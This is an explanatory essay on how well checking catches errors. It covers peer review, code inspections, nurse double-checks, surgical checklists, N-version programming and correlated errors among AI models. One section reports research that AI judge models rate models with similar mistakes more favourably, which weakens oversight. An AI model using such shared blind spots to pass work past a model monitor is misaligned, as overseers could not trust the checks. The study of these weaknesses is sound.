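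AAAI-26, a large AI conference, has also tried AI reviews. Participants who were surveyed preferred them to human reviews for technical accuracy, according to *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026), but complained that the AI misread some equations and tables and had trouble judging which problems mattered most. A survey of opinions can't show how many of the AI's objections were correct. For now, AI looks more useful for listing possible errors for reviewers to check than for deciding what to publish.

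### What authors fix in advance

Defenders of peer review argue that most of its value comes from what authors do before they submit a paper. Because authors know that critical strangers will read their work, they say, authors rerun analyses, drop weak claims and correct mistakes. A count of the errors reviewers catch leaves out these improvements.

This is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it. The organisers of ICML 2026, another machine-learning conference, let authors use Google's tool before the submission deadline. Jayaram, Cohen-Addad and colleagues report in *Retrospective on PAT x ICML 2026 AI Paper Assistant Program* that the tool gave feedback on about 4,500 papers and that 869 authors answered a survey. Among respondents whose papers contained theory, 35.4 per cent said the tool had found significant gaps that took more than an hour to fix. Among those with experimental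 results, 31 per cent said the feedback had led them to run new experiments.

These figures come from Google researchers and the conference's organisers, and satisfied authors may have been more likely to reply. Taken at face value, they show that authors will fix serious problems before submission if someone points them out. They also weaken the speed-camera argument somewhat, because many of the papers still had serious gaps less than two weeks before the deadline of a selective conference, even though their authors knew that reviewers would read them.

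Expecting a review may also frighten authors less than the argument assumes. Authors at NeurIPS in 2021 typically gave their papers about a 70 per cent chance of acceptance, but the real rate was about 26 per cent. Some papers went to two committees, and for 50 of these the authors saved effort where they saw little hope by replying only to the committee that had given the higher average score. This suggests that authors work to get accepted, so they have most reason to fix the faults that a reviewer is likely to notice. They would pay less attention to mistakes in data and code that reviewers never see.

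A conference could test the argument directly by telling a random half of its authors, well before the deadline, that someone will check their code. It could then check the code of both halves and compare how many errors it finds in each.

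## Inspections and double-checks in engineering and medicine

Journal reviewers mostly read a description of the work. Engineers and nurses can check the work itself, such as a program or a syringe, and can usually compare it with a specification or a prescription. That should make errors easier to catch, but the results vary a great deal with how they check.

### How a formal inspection works

*Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (Fagan, 1976) describes a procedure that programmers at IBM had been using for about three years. A team inspects a program when its detailed design is complete, and again when the code first compiles without errors but before anyone tests it.

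A good-sized inspection team has four people. The moderator runs the inspection and is preferably a trained programmer from an unrelated project. The others are the program's designer, its coder and a tester. If one person did two of these jobs, another programmer fills one of the roles.

At the start of a design inspection, the whole team gets an overview of the program. Each member then prepares alone by studying the documents, a list of the errors that recent inspections found most often, and a checklist of clues for spotting errors. One question on the checklist for code is whether the program tests for the right condition. For example, it might check that a switch is on when it should check that the switch is off.

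At the meeting, a reader, usually the coder, explains the design in their own words and covers every branch of the logic. The others interrupt when they see an error, which Fagan defines as anything that would make the program malfunction or miss its specified results. The moderator records the error's type and severity. Fagan doesn't let the team look for solutions during the meeting, because he thinks a team works best with one aim at a time. He also limits sessions to two hours, after which most teams find fewer errors.

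The moderator writes a report within a day, and the designer or coder has to fix every error it lists. In the follow-up, the moderator confirms that each error has been fixed. If the fixes changed more than 5 per cent of the material, the team inspects all of it again. A program can't pass the checkpoint while it still contains a known error. This rule is much stricter than a pre-mortem, where the project manager can read a warning and leave the plan unchanged.

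Programmers also learn within days which mistakes they tend to make, and Fagan says they usually make fewer of them later in the same project. He insists that managers must never use the results to appraise programmers' performance.

### How many errors inspections find

Fagan's best figure comes from a program of about 4,400 statements that two programmers wrote at the insurer Aetna in 1975. Inspections found 38 errors per thousand statements. Testing by the programmers found another eight per thousand, and neither the acceptance test nor six months of use turned up any more. Inspections thus found 82 per cent of the known errors. In one case of systems programming, they found about two-thirds.

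These rates can't be compared directly with the much lower rates of journal reviewers in planted-error studies, because Fagan's total includes only errors that somebody eventually noticed. Any that stayed hidden would make the inspection look better than it was. He was also reporting on his own method, and he warns that IBM's results may not be representative. A more informative comparison, within IBM, found that inspected code produced 38 per cent fewer errors in later testing than code that had gone through a walk-through, a looser meeting led by the code's author. However, Fagan doesn't say that programs were assigned to the two methods at random.

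Reading speed seems to matter. For systems programming, Fagan suggests covering about 130 lines of design or 150 lines of code an hour in the meeting. Later researchers linked reviews faster than 200 lines an hour with lower-quality software. But the Aetna team read more than 500 statements an hour and still found most of the known errors, so the right speed probably depends on how difficult the program is. Teams may also read fast because they are short of time or don't expect to find anything, in which case a speed limit alone won't fix the problem.

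The value of the meeting is less certain. Fagan says people find some errors while preparing but many more in the meeting. However, Lawrence Votta of AT&T Bell Laboratories found in 1993 that meetings added only about 4 per cent to the defects reviewers had already found alone. Both could be right. Fagan's participants prepare mainly to understand the program, so they do most of their searching in the meeting. If reviewers search thoroughly for defects beforehand, there are few left to find in the meeting.

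CIO's *Rethinking software development, testing and inspection* describes an experiment at Bell Laboratories in which Adam Porter and his colleagues randomly assigned one, two or four reviewers to a team, and sometimes had two separate teams inspect the same code. None of these changes significantly affected the share of defects found, though some made inspections take much longer. Votta estimated that scheduling meetings wasted 20 per cent of the time a traditional inspection took from start to finish.

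### Code review today

Most software teams have replaced these meetings with online review. A programmer submits a change, and one or more colleagues read it when they have time, comment on particular lines and approve it or ask for revisions. This takes much less staff time than an inspection, but reviewers often have no checklist, no set reading speed and no moderator to make sure they prepare.

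Bacchelli and Bird (2013), in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, studied code review at Microsoft. They watched and interviewed 17 people, surveyed 873 programmers and 165 managers, and classified 570 review comments. Finding defects was the most popular reason for doing reviews, and 44 per cent of the programmers ranked it first. But only 14 per cent of the comments concerned defects, while 29 per cent suggested improvements such as clearer code or the removal of unused lines. Of the 78 comments about defects, 65 concerned logic problems, mostly simple ones, and five concerned security.

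Bacchelli and Bird don't know how many defects the code contained, so these percentages aren't detection rates. They don't measure the value of the comments either, since one that prevents a security breach may be worth a hundred about spacing. The interviews are better evidence that reviewers miss important problems. One senior developer reported seeing quite a few reviews in which someone commented on formatting but overlooked a security fault.

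Reviewers' main difficulty was understanding the change. They often didn't know why the author had made it or how it would affect the rest of the program. In the survey, 91 per cent of programmers said that unfamiliar files took longer to review, and 82 per cent said that people who knew the files gave different feedback, which was generally deeper. A reviewer who is short of time can still comment on things like unclear names, which take little understanding to notice.

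Programmers also valued review for spreading knowledge around the team and suggesting better solutions. A team might reasonably keep doing reviews for these reasons, but it shouldn't count on reviews to catch serious errors.

In *The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation* (2014), McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues studied four releases of three open-source products: Qt, which programmers use to build applications, and VTK and ITK, which process images. For each component, they compared the share of changes that someone had reviewed with the number of defects fixed in the six months after release. They controlled for other likely causes of defects, such as the component's size and its earlier defects.

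Components with a larger share of reviewed changes tended to have fewer defects, but that share significantly affected the defect predictions in only two of the four releases. In Qt 5.0, every change had been reviewed in about 90 per cent of all components and in 87 per cent of those that later proved defective, so complete coverage hardly distinguished good components from bad ones.

Reviewers' behaviour was more informative. McIntosh and his co-authors separately analysed components in which every change had been reviewed, leaving out VTK because it had too few of them. In all three remaining releases, components had more defects when more of their changes had been approved without discussion. In one Qt release, defects were also more common where authors had approved more of their own changes, and in the other, where reviews had been hastier. A later paper, *An empirical study of the impact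 of modern code review practices*, found that reviewers' expertise mattered too.

The size of the effect is uncertain. According to the 2014 model, a typical Qt 5.0 component would have at least one defect if fewer than 60 per cent of its changes had been reviewed. But the researchers rounded every positive fraction up to a whole defect, so a prediction of one defect could have been 0.1 before rounding. Poor review may not have caused the defects, either. Some of the least discussed code existed only to support an older version of Qt, and programmers who neglect a component in review may neglect it in other ways.

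AI has made the shortage of attention worse by giving reviewers more code to read. Faros AI (2025), in *The AI Productivity Paradox*, analysed data from more than 10,000 developers. Developers on teams that used AI heavily merged 98 per cent more changes, and the average change was more than twice as large, but review times were 91 per cent longer. In a survey that the software company Sonar published in January 2026, 96 per cent of developers said they didn't fully trust AI-generated code to work correctly, but only 48 per cent said they always checked it before adding it to a project.

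Both companies sell products to teams with these problems, and neither set of figures measures how many defects reviewers miss. The figures do suggest that many human reviewers aren't keeping up. At 200 lines an hour, a reviewer would need ten hours to read 2,000 lines, which an AI system can write in a small fraction of that time. If the person submitting a change didn't write it and doesn't fully understand it, the reviewer may also have nobody to ask about the reason for it.

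### Two nurses and one dose

Many hospitals require two nurses to check a high-risk drug before a patient receives it. Suppose a child needs 5 milligrams, but the first nurse misplaces a decimal point and prepares 50. In an independent double-check, the second nurse works out the dose from the prescription without hearing the first nurse's answer, and then they compare. In a primed check, the first nurse says something like "this is 50 milligrams, can you check it?" The second nurse now has that number in mind, and may see 50 on the syringe and agree.

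For *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020), Westbrook, Li and colleagues watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses in an Australian children's hospital. Observers recorded what each nurse gave and how the nurses checked it. A reviewer who didn't know about the checks then compared each dose with the patient's records to find errors.

Hospital policy required a double-check for 3,563 of the doses. Nurses completed one for 93.5 per cent of these, but they did an independent check for only 36 doses (1 per cent) and a primed check for 3,296 (92.5 per cent). For the remaining 231 they did an incomplete check or none.

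Double-checking made no measurable difference to the error rate. *Errors in administration of medicine*, by Westbrook's team at Macquarie University, reports 72 errors per 100 double-checked doses and 71 per 100 single-checked doses. Most errors were minor, but 11 to 13 per cent could have caused moderate or serious harm. After the team adjusted for other differences, the odds of an error were 11 per cent lower with a double-check, but the data were consistent with anything from a fall of about a third to a rise of about a fifth.

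That is good evidence against expecting much from primed checks. It says almost nothing about independent ones, because there were so few of them.

Nurses also chose to double-check 416 doses for which policy didn't require it. The odds of an error were 29 per cent lower for these doses than for optional ones that weren't double-checked, and the errors were potentially less severe. A colleague may give full attention to a nurse who asks for help because something looks odd, but probably not to one who asks forty times a week. But nurses who ask for more checks may also be more careful, so the study can't show that the checking itself prevented errors.

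Each double-check took an average of 6.4 minutes. With more than 1,200 required a day, the checks took about 133 hours of the second nurses' time daily and cost the hospital 2.7 million Australian dollars a year.

Evidence from other hospitals is thin. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019), a systematic review by Alain Koyama and four co-authors, including Westbrook, found 13 studies and rated only three as good. None measured harm to patients. The largest trial covered more than 129,000 doses on Australian geriatric wards and found 2.12 errors per thousand with double-checking, against 2.98 with single-checking. But the researchers relied on patients' charts and voluntary incident reports. Published medication error rates are usually 20 to 25 per cent of doses, so the trial probably missed nearly all the errors.

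A trial of double-checking insulin injections also seemed to show a benefit at first, but the benefit was no longer significant once the researchers accounted for the same nurse having given many of the doses. They also counted errors differently in the two groups, relying on nurses to report their own mistakes for double-checked doses, which would have made double-checking look better than it was.

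The clearest positive result comes from a simulation with planted errors, in which 43 pairs of nurses treated a mock patient. Of those who double-checked, 33 per cent noticed the wrong dose, compared with 9 per cent of those who single-checked, though with so few nurses the difference could be due to chance. Everyone who double-checked noticed the wrong drug, compared with 54 per cent of the others. Nurses who checked independently caught both errors more often than nurses whose partner had primed them. But the double-checked drug was insulin and the single-checked one was a sedative, and nurses may be warier of insulin whether or not they have to double-check it.

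One good observational study, of 1,058 doses in a Finnish hospital, also favours double-checking. The odds of an error were 56 per cent lower for double-checked doses. Koyama and his co-authors still conclude that the evidence is insufficient to show that two checks are better than one.

The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, an American organisation, replied in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers* that hospitals should keep using independent double-checks judiciously. This is compatible with the review, since a lack of good studies doesn't show that a method fails, though it doesn't justify checking every dose either.

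Instructions to check independently are hard to follow on a busy ward. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 studies and found that nurses skipped checks because of interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded medication rooms or the lack of a second nurse. Some also thought the risk was too low to justify a check. In one children's hospital that Koyama's review covers, nurses followed most of the steps at least 90 per cent of the time but double-checked the dose calculation only 30 per cent of the time. A fresh calculation would be most useful at that step, which is also one of the slowest.

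Zhao's team recommends requiring independent checks only in higher-risk situations and giving nurses the staff and time to do them. Reminders, training and barcode systems can increase the number of checks, but few studies have tested them well. A record of two signatures also doesn't show whether the second nurse did the calculation.

### The surgical checklist

The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items for the whole operating team to confirm during three pauses: before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the operating room. The team confirms, for example, that it has the right patient, has given any antibiotics in time and has left no sponge inside the patient.

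Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population*, tested the checklist in eight hospitals, from Seattle and London to New Delhi and a town in rural Tanzania. They followed 3,733 patients before the hospitals introduced it and 3,955 afterwards. The death rate fell from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent, and the share of patients with complications fell from 11 to 7 per cent.

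Hospitals in many countries adopted the checklist, and in 2010 Ontario began requiring hospitals to report publicly on their use of one. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared surgical outcomes at 101 hospitals in the three months before and the three months after each adopted a checklist. With more than 100,000 operations in each period, the study could have detected a much smaller effect than the one Haynes's team reported. The death rate fell from 0.71 to 0.65 per cent and the complication rate from 3.86 to 3.82 per cent, but either change could have been due to chance.

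One explanation is that Ontario's surgical teams often didn't use the checklist properly. The hospitals reported nearly complete compliance, but a nurse can tick every box while the surgeon is still washing his hands. The patient-safety researcher Lucian Leape made this argument in a commentary published with the Ontario study, adding that teams need training and time to change how they work. The hospitals in the 2009 study had chosen to take part, and local leaders and researchers introduced the checklist and collected data. Even so, teams there carried out all six measured safety steps in only 57 per cent of operations, up from 34 per cent.

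Ontario's patients also had less to gain, because fewer of them were dying in the first place. This can't be the whole explanation, since complications also fell in the richer hospitals in the 2009 study.

Alternatively, the original result may have been too optimistic. The 2009 study had no control group, so the hospitals might have been improving anyway, and staff may have taken more care because they knew researchers were watching. The Ontario study also compared hospitals before and after, but it used routine records, which gave staff less reason to change their behaviour but probably missed some complications.

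A Norwegian trial published in 2015 gives some support to the checklist. Haugen and colleagues randomised the order in which surgical specialties at two hospitals began using it, which makes it easier to separate the checklist's effect from general improvement. Complications fell from 19.9 to 11.5 per cent. Together, the studies suggest that a checklist can help where staff use it carefully, but that requiring one doesn't ensure careful use.

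### Completing a check and doing the work

Where checking worked better in these fields, people examined a defined object, such as a finished piece of code or one patient's operation, against a clear standard for what counted as an error. They got an answer quickly, and someone then had to fix the problem. Fagan's inspections had all of these features, along with a moderator who made sure the fixes happened. The airport red teams also had a clear standard and quick results, but nobody had to repair the faults they found.

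Modern code review is less closely tied to a clear standard. A program either meets its specification or doesn't, but a reviewer who hasn't understood the specification can still comment on whether the code is tidy. People who check strategic plans have no specification at all, so success with code or surgery is only weak evidence that the same procedures would improve a war plan or a corporate strategy.

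Primed double-checks show that a well-defined task isn't enough to make a check work. The nurses in Westbrook's study had a syringe, a prescription and the chance to correct a mistake before it reached the child, but most of them lacked a second person who had worked out the answer alone. The hospital's records showed that two people had checked a dose, but it needed observers at the bedside to learn how rarely the second nurse had done so independently.

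## Independence: why several reviewers can miss the same error

A second nurse who checks a syringe after hearing the first nurse's answer adds little. Reviewers can also miss the same mistake without hearing each other's answers, because people who learned the same methods tend to find the same things hard. The value of an extra reviewer depends on how often reviewers miss the same mistakes.

### The ideal case

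Suppose each reviewer finds 30 per cent of the flaws in a plan, which is roughly how *BMJ* reviewers did with serious errors. Suppose also that their misses are statistically independent, meaning that knowing one reviewer missed a flaw doesn't help you predict whether another will. The first reviewer misses 70 per cent of the flaws. The second misses 70 per cent of those, which leaves 49 per cent, and a third leaves 34.3 per cent. Three reviewers therefore find 65.7 per cent. In general, if each of n reviewers finds a flaw with probability p, the chance that at least one of them finds it is

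1 − (1 − p)^n

With ten reviewers, the figure is 97 per cent.

### Shared blind spots

Now suppose that half of the flaws are invisible to everyone in the group, perhaps because nobody learned to look for them, and that each reviewer finds 60 per cent of the rest. Each still finds 30 per cent overall, but three of them together find only 46.8 per cent (0.5 × (1 − 0.4³)), and adding more reviewers can never raise the total above half.

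| Reviewers | Found if misses are independent | Found with shared blind spots |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 51% | 42% |
| 3 | 65.7% | 46.8% |
| 10 | 97.2% | Just under 50% |

Individual scores can't reveal the problem, because they are the same in both columns. Comparing the reviewers' lists can even make the problem worse. Inspectors sometimes estimate the total number of flaws from the overlap between two lists, much as ecologists estimate a fish population by marking some fish and counting how many they catch again. If a plan has 100 flaws, two reviewers with these blind spots would each find 30, including 18 that both found. The usual estimate of the total would be 30 × 30 ÷ 18, or 50. Together the reviewers would have found 42 flaws, so the team would think 8 remained when there were actually 58.

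Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, worked out a general version of this problem for computer programs. Their key idea, according to *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, was that some of the inputs a program receives are more difficult than others. Applied to two reviewers with similar abilities, the result is

chance that both miss a flaw = (average miss rate)² + variance of the miss rate across flaws

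In the example, reviewers always miss the same half of the flaws and miss each flaw in the other half 40 per cent of the time. The average miss rate is 0.7, and the rate for each half differs from it by 0.3, so the variance is 0.3², or 0.09. The chance that two reviewers both miss a flaw is therefore 0.7² + 0.09 = 0.58, so together they find 42 per cent of the flaws, as the table shows.

The reviewers in this model don't copy or talk to each other. Their misses coincide only because some flaws are harder to see, so keeping them in separate rooms wouldn't help, but using reviewers who find different things hard would. Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller later extended the model to cover this case. If two reviewers could each see a different half of the flaws, and each found 60 per cent of that half, together they would find 60 per cent of all the flaws, compared with 51 per cent if their misses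 were independent. Real reviewers are unlikely to complement each other so completely, but even a partial difference helps.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Eckhardt and Lee studied N-version programming, in which several programmers write the same program separately, a computer runs every version, and the system uses the answer that most versions give. A version that fails on an input is like a reviewer who misses a flaw. By the mid-1980s, engineers had used pairs of separately written programs to control the wing flaps of the Airbus A310 and to run Swedish railway signals, which turned red if the two programs disagreed. Some advocates argued that each version would need less testing, and someone even suggested buying programs by mail order from hobbyists.

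The case for ultra-high reliability depended on separately written programs failing independently. Knight and Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine write separate versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They gave the students the same specification and told them not to discuss the project with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. In 1984, Knight and Leveson ran all 27 programs on a million more inputs and compared the answers with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests.

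Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst succeeded on 99 per cent of the inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the 126 or so expected if the programs had failed independently. On two of those inputs, eight programs failed.

Shared teachers can't explain this, because all the common faults in the preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities. Four of the programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact arithmetic but not with a computer's rounding. Others checked whether three points lay on a straight line by testing for an angle of zero, and forgot that the angle could also be 180 degrees. Even the most experienced real-time programmer in the group, who had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, made several of the same mistakes as others.

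Programs could also fail together because of different mistakes. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990), in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, examined the faults in all 27 versions. Some faults that made programs fail on the same inputs seemed unrelated, and sometimes they were in quite different parts of the code. This fits Eckhardt and Lee's idea that difficulty depends partly on the input.

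### The dispute over the result

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students blamed the result on casual development and too little testing. They thought a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. In their own experiment with six programs, they had found only one identical pair among the 82 faults they removed before accepting the programs.

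Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that a vote goes wrong when most of the programs fail on the same input, whether or not their faults are identical. They found no sign that the UCLA team had tested for independent failures. They also argued that the UCLA specification described the algorithms in such detail that the six programs had little room to differ. A group led by NASA's David Eckhardt, which tested 20 programs for *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, had also rejected the assumption that programs fail independently. The group included John Kelly, one of the critics, which makes its agreement with Knight and Leveson more persuasive.

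Knight and Leveson claimed only that the failures in their experiment were not independent, and the critics seem to have been arguing against a broader claim. Voting still helped a great deal. An average version failed on about 700 inputs in a million, and a majority vote among three versions failed on about 40. If the failures had been independent, the vote would have failed on only about one. An engineer who assumed independence would therefore have thought the system dozens of times safer than it was.

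Engineers may never be able to check the assumption of independence in the most critical systems. American aviation regulators in effect wanted such systems to fail no more than once in a billion hours (more than 100,000 years). Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't establish independence at that level of reliability.

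### Information, command and money

Knight and Leveson's students worked apart, but they all used the same specification and had learned similar mathematics. A reviewer can likewise be independent in one way and dependent in another. IEEE 1012, an engineering standard for verifying software, distinguishes three kinds of independence:

- Technical independence means that the checkers did not help to develop the system and that they form their own understanding of the problem.
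- Managerial independence means that they answer to a different organisation from the developers and decide for themselves what to examine and how.
- Financial independence means that the developers don't control the checkers' budget.

NASA applies the same thinking in its independent verification programme in West Virginia, whose engineers analyse the software for selected missions. The agency's safety office oversees the programme, so the engineers don't answer to the managers of the missions they check.

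Technical independence mainly helps reviewers notice flaws. Managerial independence helps them examine areas the developers would rather they avoided, and report what they find. Financial independence matters because a developer who controls the budget can cut short an unwelcome review, and a company that pays its own auditor has similar power over the audit.

None of these kinds of independence can replace the others. An outside firm with a secure budget may still miss an error if its engineers rely on the same incorrect textbook as the developers. A colleague from another field may notice the error at once but keep quiet because the project's manager decides whether she is promoted. Team B's members were independent of the CIA but much less independent of one another, because the organisers had chosen them for their similar views.

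### What distance costs

Outsiders usually know less about the work, so their comments can be shallower, as Microsoft's programmers found with code review. An outsider may spend the first week learning what an insider already knows, or raise objections that the team answered months ago.

The earlier example shows how much less skilled an outsider can be and still be the better choice of second reviewer. One insider finds 30 per cent of the flaws, and a second insider with the same blind spots adds 12 percentage points. Suppose the second reviewer is instead an outsider who finds only 25 per cent of the flaws but is equally likely to find any of them. She would find a quarter of the 70 per cent that the first reviewer missed, adding 17.5 points, which is more than the second insider adds. If her detection rate fell below about 17 per cent, the second insider would add more.

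AI models provide some direct evidence on the trade-off, because researchers can test many combinations cheaply. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models write programs for 224 problems, discarded programs that failed some basic tests, and simulated majority votes among the rest. When three programs came from different models, voting achieved 44 per cent of the improvement that would have been possible if the programs had failed independently, compared with 27 per cent when all three came from one model. But no combination was more reliable than the best model working alone. The strongest pair of models, which included GPT-OSS, reached 97 per cent reliability, while GPT-OSS alone reached 98 per cent.

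A majority vote is a hard test of diversity because two weak members can outvote a strong one, whereas in a review, one person who notices a flaw may be enough. Still, the result is a reason not to choose reviewers only because they differ from one another.

Organisations can reduce the drawbacks of a reviewer's distance from the team by controlling when she gets information. She could first read the requirements and write down what she expects a good design to do, and only then hear the team's explanation. She would have her own view to compare with the team's, and would still benefit from what the team knows.

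### When checkers rely on one another

So far we have assumed that reviewers work equally hard however many of them there are. The political scientist Scott Sagan questioned that assumption in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, a 2004 article on proposals to post more guards at American nuclear facilities after the September 11 attacks. *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004) summarises his three reasons why more guards might mean less security.

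One reason is the common-mode error, a fault that disables every part of a system at once. In a passage quoted by Farnam Street, a website about decision-making, Sagan warns that "independence in theory (or in design) is not necessarily independence in fact". An extra guard, for example, could help thieves get past the others. Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because a single vibration affected a component and both its backups. Paté-Cornell, Dillon and Guikema (2004), in *On the Limitations of Redundancies in the Improvement of System Reliability*, point out that backup components may be under the same loads as the originals, although adding a backup generally makes failure less likely.

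Sagan's next reason is social shirking, in which each person relaxes because others are also on watch. Suppose one reviewer working alone finds 30 per cent of the flaws, and reviewers' misses are independent. If three reviewers each relax and find 20 per cent, together they will find 48.8 per cent. If each finds only 10 per cent, together they will find 27.1 per cent, which is less than the one reviewer found alone. The last reason is overcompensation, in which people take bigger risks because they feel protected. A programmer who expects three colleagues to read her code might skip her own tests.

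*Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004), a commentary published with Sagan's article, says the argument applies to almost any decision about how many people to assign to a safety-critical task. The argument is still a theory, and how often it holds is an open question. *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) used a computer simulation of a simple security system and found support for two of Sagan's three mechanisms. Common-mode errors could make extra guards counterproductive, and shirking made that effect worse as well as wasting effort. Overcompensation did not make the system backfire. These results show what is possible under the simulation's assumptions, but they don't measure how much real guards or reviewers relax.

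Shirking should be easier to prevent when people can see who did what. An editor could ask each reviewer to write a separate report before seeing anyone else's, and could sometimes plant an error to find out who is still checking carefully. Giving each reviewer a different part of the work would also make responsibility clear, but then nobody else would catch the errors that reviewer missed.

### Errors that AI models share

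Many developers now use one AI model to check another, so it matters whether the models make the same mistakes. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI systems in place of students. They used five coding tools with 23 models and asked for programs in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests.

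More than half of the 48 programs never failed in a million tests. But at least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of the faulty programs made the same geometrical mistake. To decide whether three points fitted inside a circle of a given size, they calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger than the smallest circle that contains them. Using different programming languages did little to prevent shared failures. Of the 146 pairs of programs that were written in different languages and both had failures, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs.

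Voting helped here, as it had with the students' programs. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for groups of three. The experiment covers only one problem, and the problem's specification is decades old, so the models may have learned from the same published discussions of it.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company had more errors in common, but models from different companies could also make the same errors. A Google model and a Writer model, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer on more than 99 per cent of the questions that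 both got wrong.

More accurate models also had more similar errors, which is a bad sign if the trend continues. Some of that similarity may come from mistakes in the answer key, since two models that both gave the correct answer would be marked as making the same error. But Nogueira and colleagues found that in code, stronger models had less in common with other models than weaker ones did, so the trend may depend on the task. Most models in both studies are also well behind current ones.

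*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a more recent test, in which models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. For 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one of the 15 was right, but the vote gave no way to tell which one.

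Forecasts have the same problem. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77. If n forecasters are equally accurate and each pair's errors have a correlation of r, then

variance of the average error = variance of one forecaster's error × (1 + (n − 1)r) ÷ n

Averaging three independent forecasters would cut the variance by two-thirds. With a correlation of 0.77, averaging three models cuts it by only about 15 per cent. Earlier research usually put the correlation between human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3, and at 0.2, averaging three people would cut the variance by about half. The comparison is rough because the correlation also depends on the questions. For example, a surprising event makes nearly every forecaster wrong in the same direction.

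### One model reviewing another

A model that shares an author's mistake will probably approve it. Kim and colleagues showed how this distorts scores when one model's answers are used as the key for marking other models. The marking model overrated less accurate models because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own, and it underrated more accurate ones because it rejected their correct answers to questions it had got wrong. A developer who uses an older model to check a newer one could therefore see some of the newer model's best answers marked wrong, while mistakes that both models make go undetected.

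Unlike a fixed answer key, a real reviewer can be persuaded by an argument. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested something closer to this by having nine models judge whether other models' written answers were right. All nine gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy. One large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model right 71 per cent of the time and a large Llama model right 67 per cent of the time. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the small Qwen model had scored only 41 per cent and the Llama model 51 per cent.

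Giving one model five different instructions may not produce five independent reviewers. Nogueira and colleagues told their models to produce unconventional solutions in some trials, but this had almost no effect on which tests the programs failed. Those models were writing programs, though, and a model might respond better when told to review as a sceptic. Failures were also more alike on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, where a second opinion would be especially useful.

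Pooling objections avoids the main weakness of voting, because a single model can raise a flaw that all the others missed. This is how the AI systems in Litvak's test found more planted errors together than the best of them found alone. But false alarms also accumulate. If three models each independently object to 10 per cent of the sound passages, together they will object to about 27 per cent.

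Running the code or checking a figure against the original data can settle some objections without relying on any model's opinion. For the rest, a developer could collect mistakes the first model has made and see how many a second model catches. A model with a lower overall score might do better on that test than a stronger one from the first model's family.

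## Incentives: who pays the reviewer and who bears the loss

A reviewer who sees a flaw may still approve the work if she gains more by approving it. Managers often hope to prevent this with "shared incentives", which can mean two nearly opposite things. The reviewer may share the author's reward for finishing, as when everyone on a project gets a bonus if it launches on time, or she may share the loss if the work fails, as when an engineer has to fly in the aircraft she inspected.

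Suppose a reviewer gets a bonus B if a project goes ahead and loses an amount L if it then fails. If she cares only about money and puts the chance of failure at p, she will approve the project whenever

B > p × L

If a reviewer gets a £10,000 bonus for approving a plan and loses £20,000 if it fails, she approves anything with less than a 50 per cent chance of failing. If the possible loss is £200,000, she objects to anything above 5 per cent. If she bears no loss, she approves everything and has no reason to look for flaws.

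Many people have both incentives to some degree. An employee who owns shares in her company gains from a quick launch and loses from a disaster, but the launch comes this quarter, and she may sell her shares before any disaster.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on reviewers paid by the people they review comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. In *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues report a two-year experiment they ran with the state's pollution regulator.

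Since 1996, highly polluting plants in Gujarat have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. The auditor visits in three seasons, measures pollution in the plant's waste water and chimney gases, and sends a report to the plant and the regulator. Under the normal system, the plant chose and paid the auditor, so the auditor was not financially independent and could get more work by being known as lenient.

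Duflo and colleagues estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost roughly 40,000 rupees. Plants reported paying 24,000 on average, and auditors and plants said in interviews that a report could cost as little as 10,000. At those prices, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

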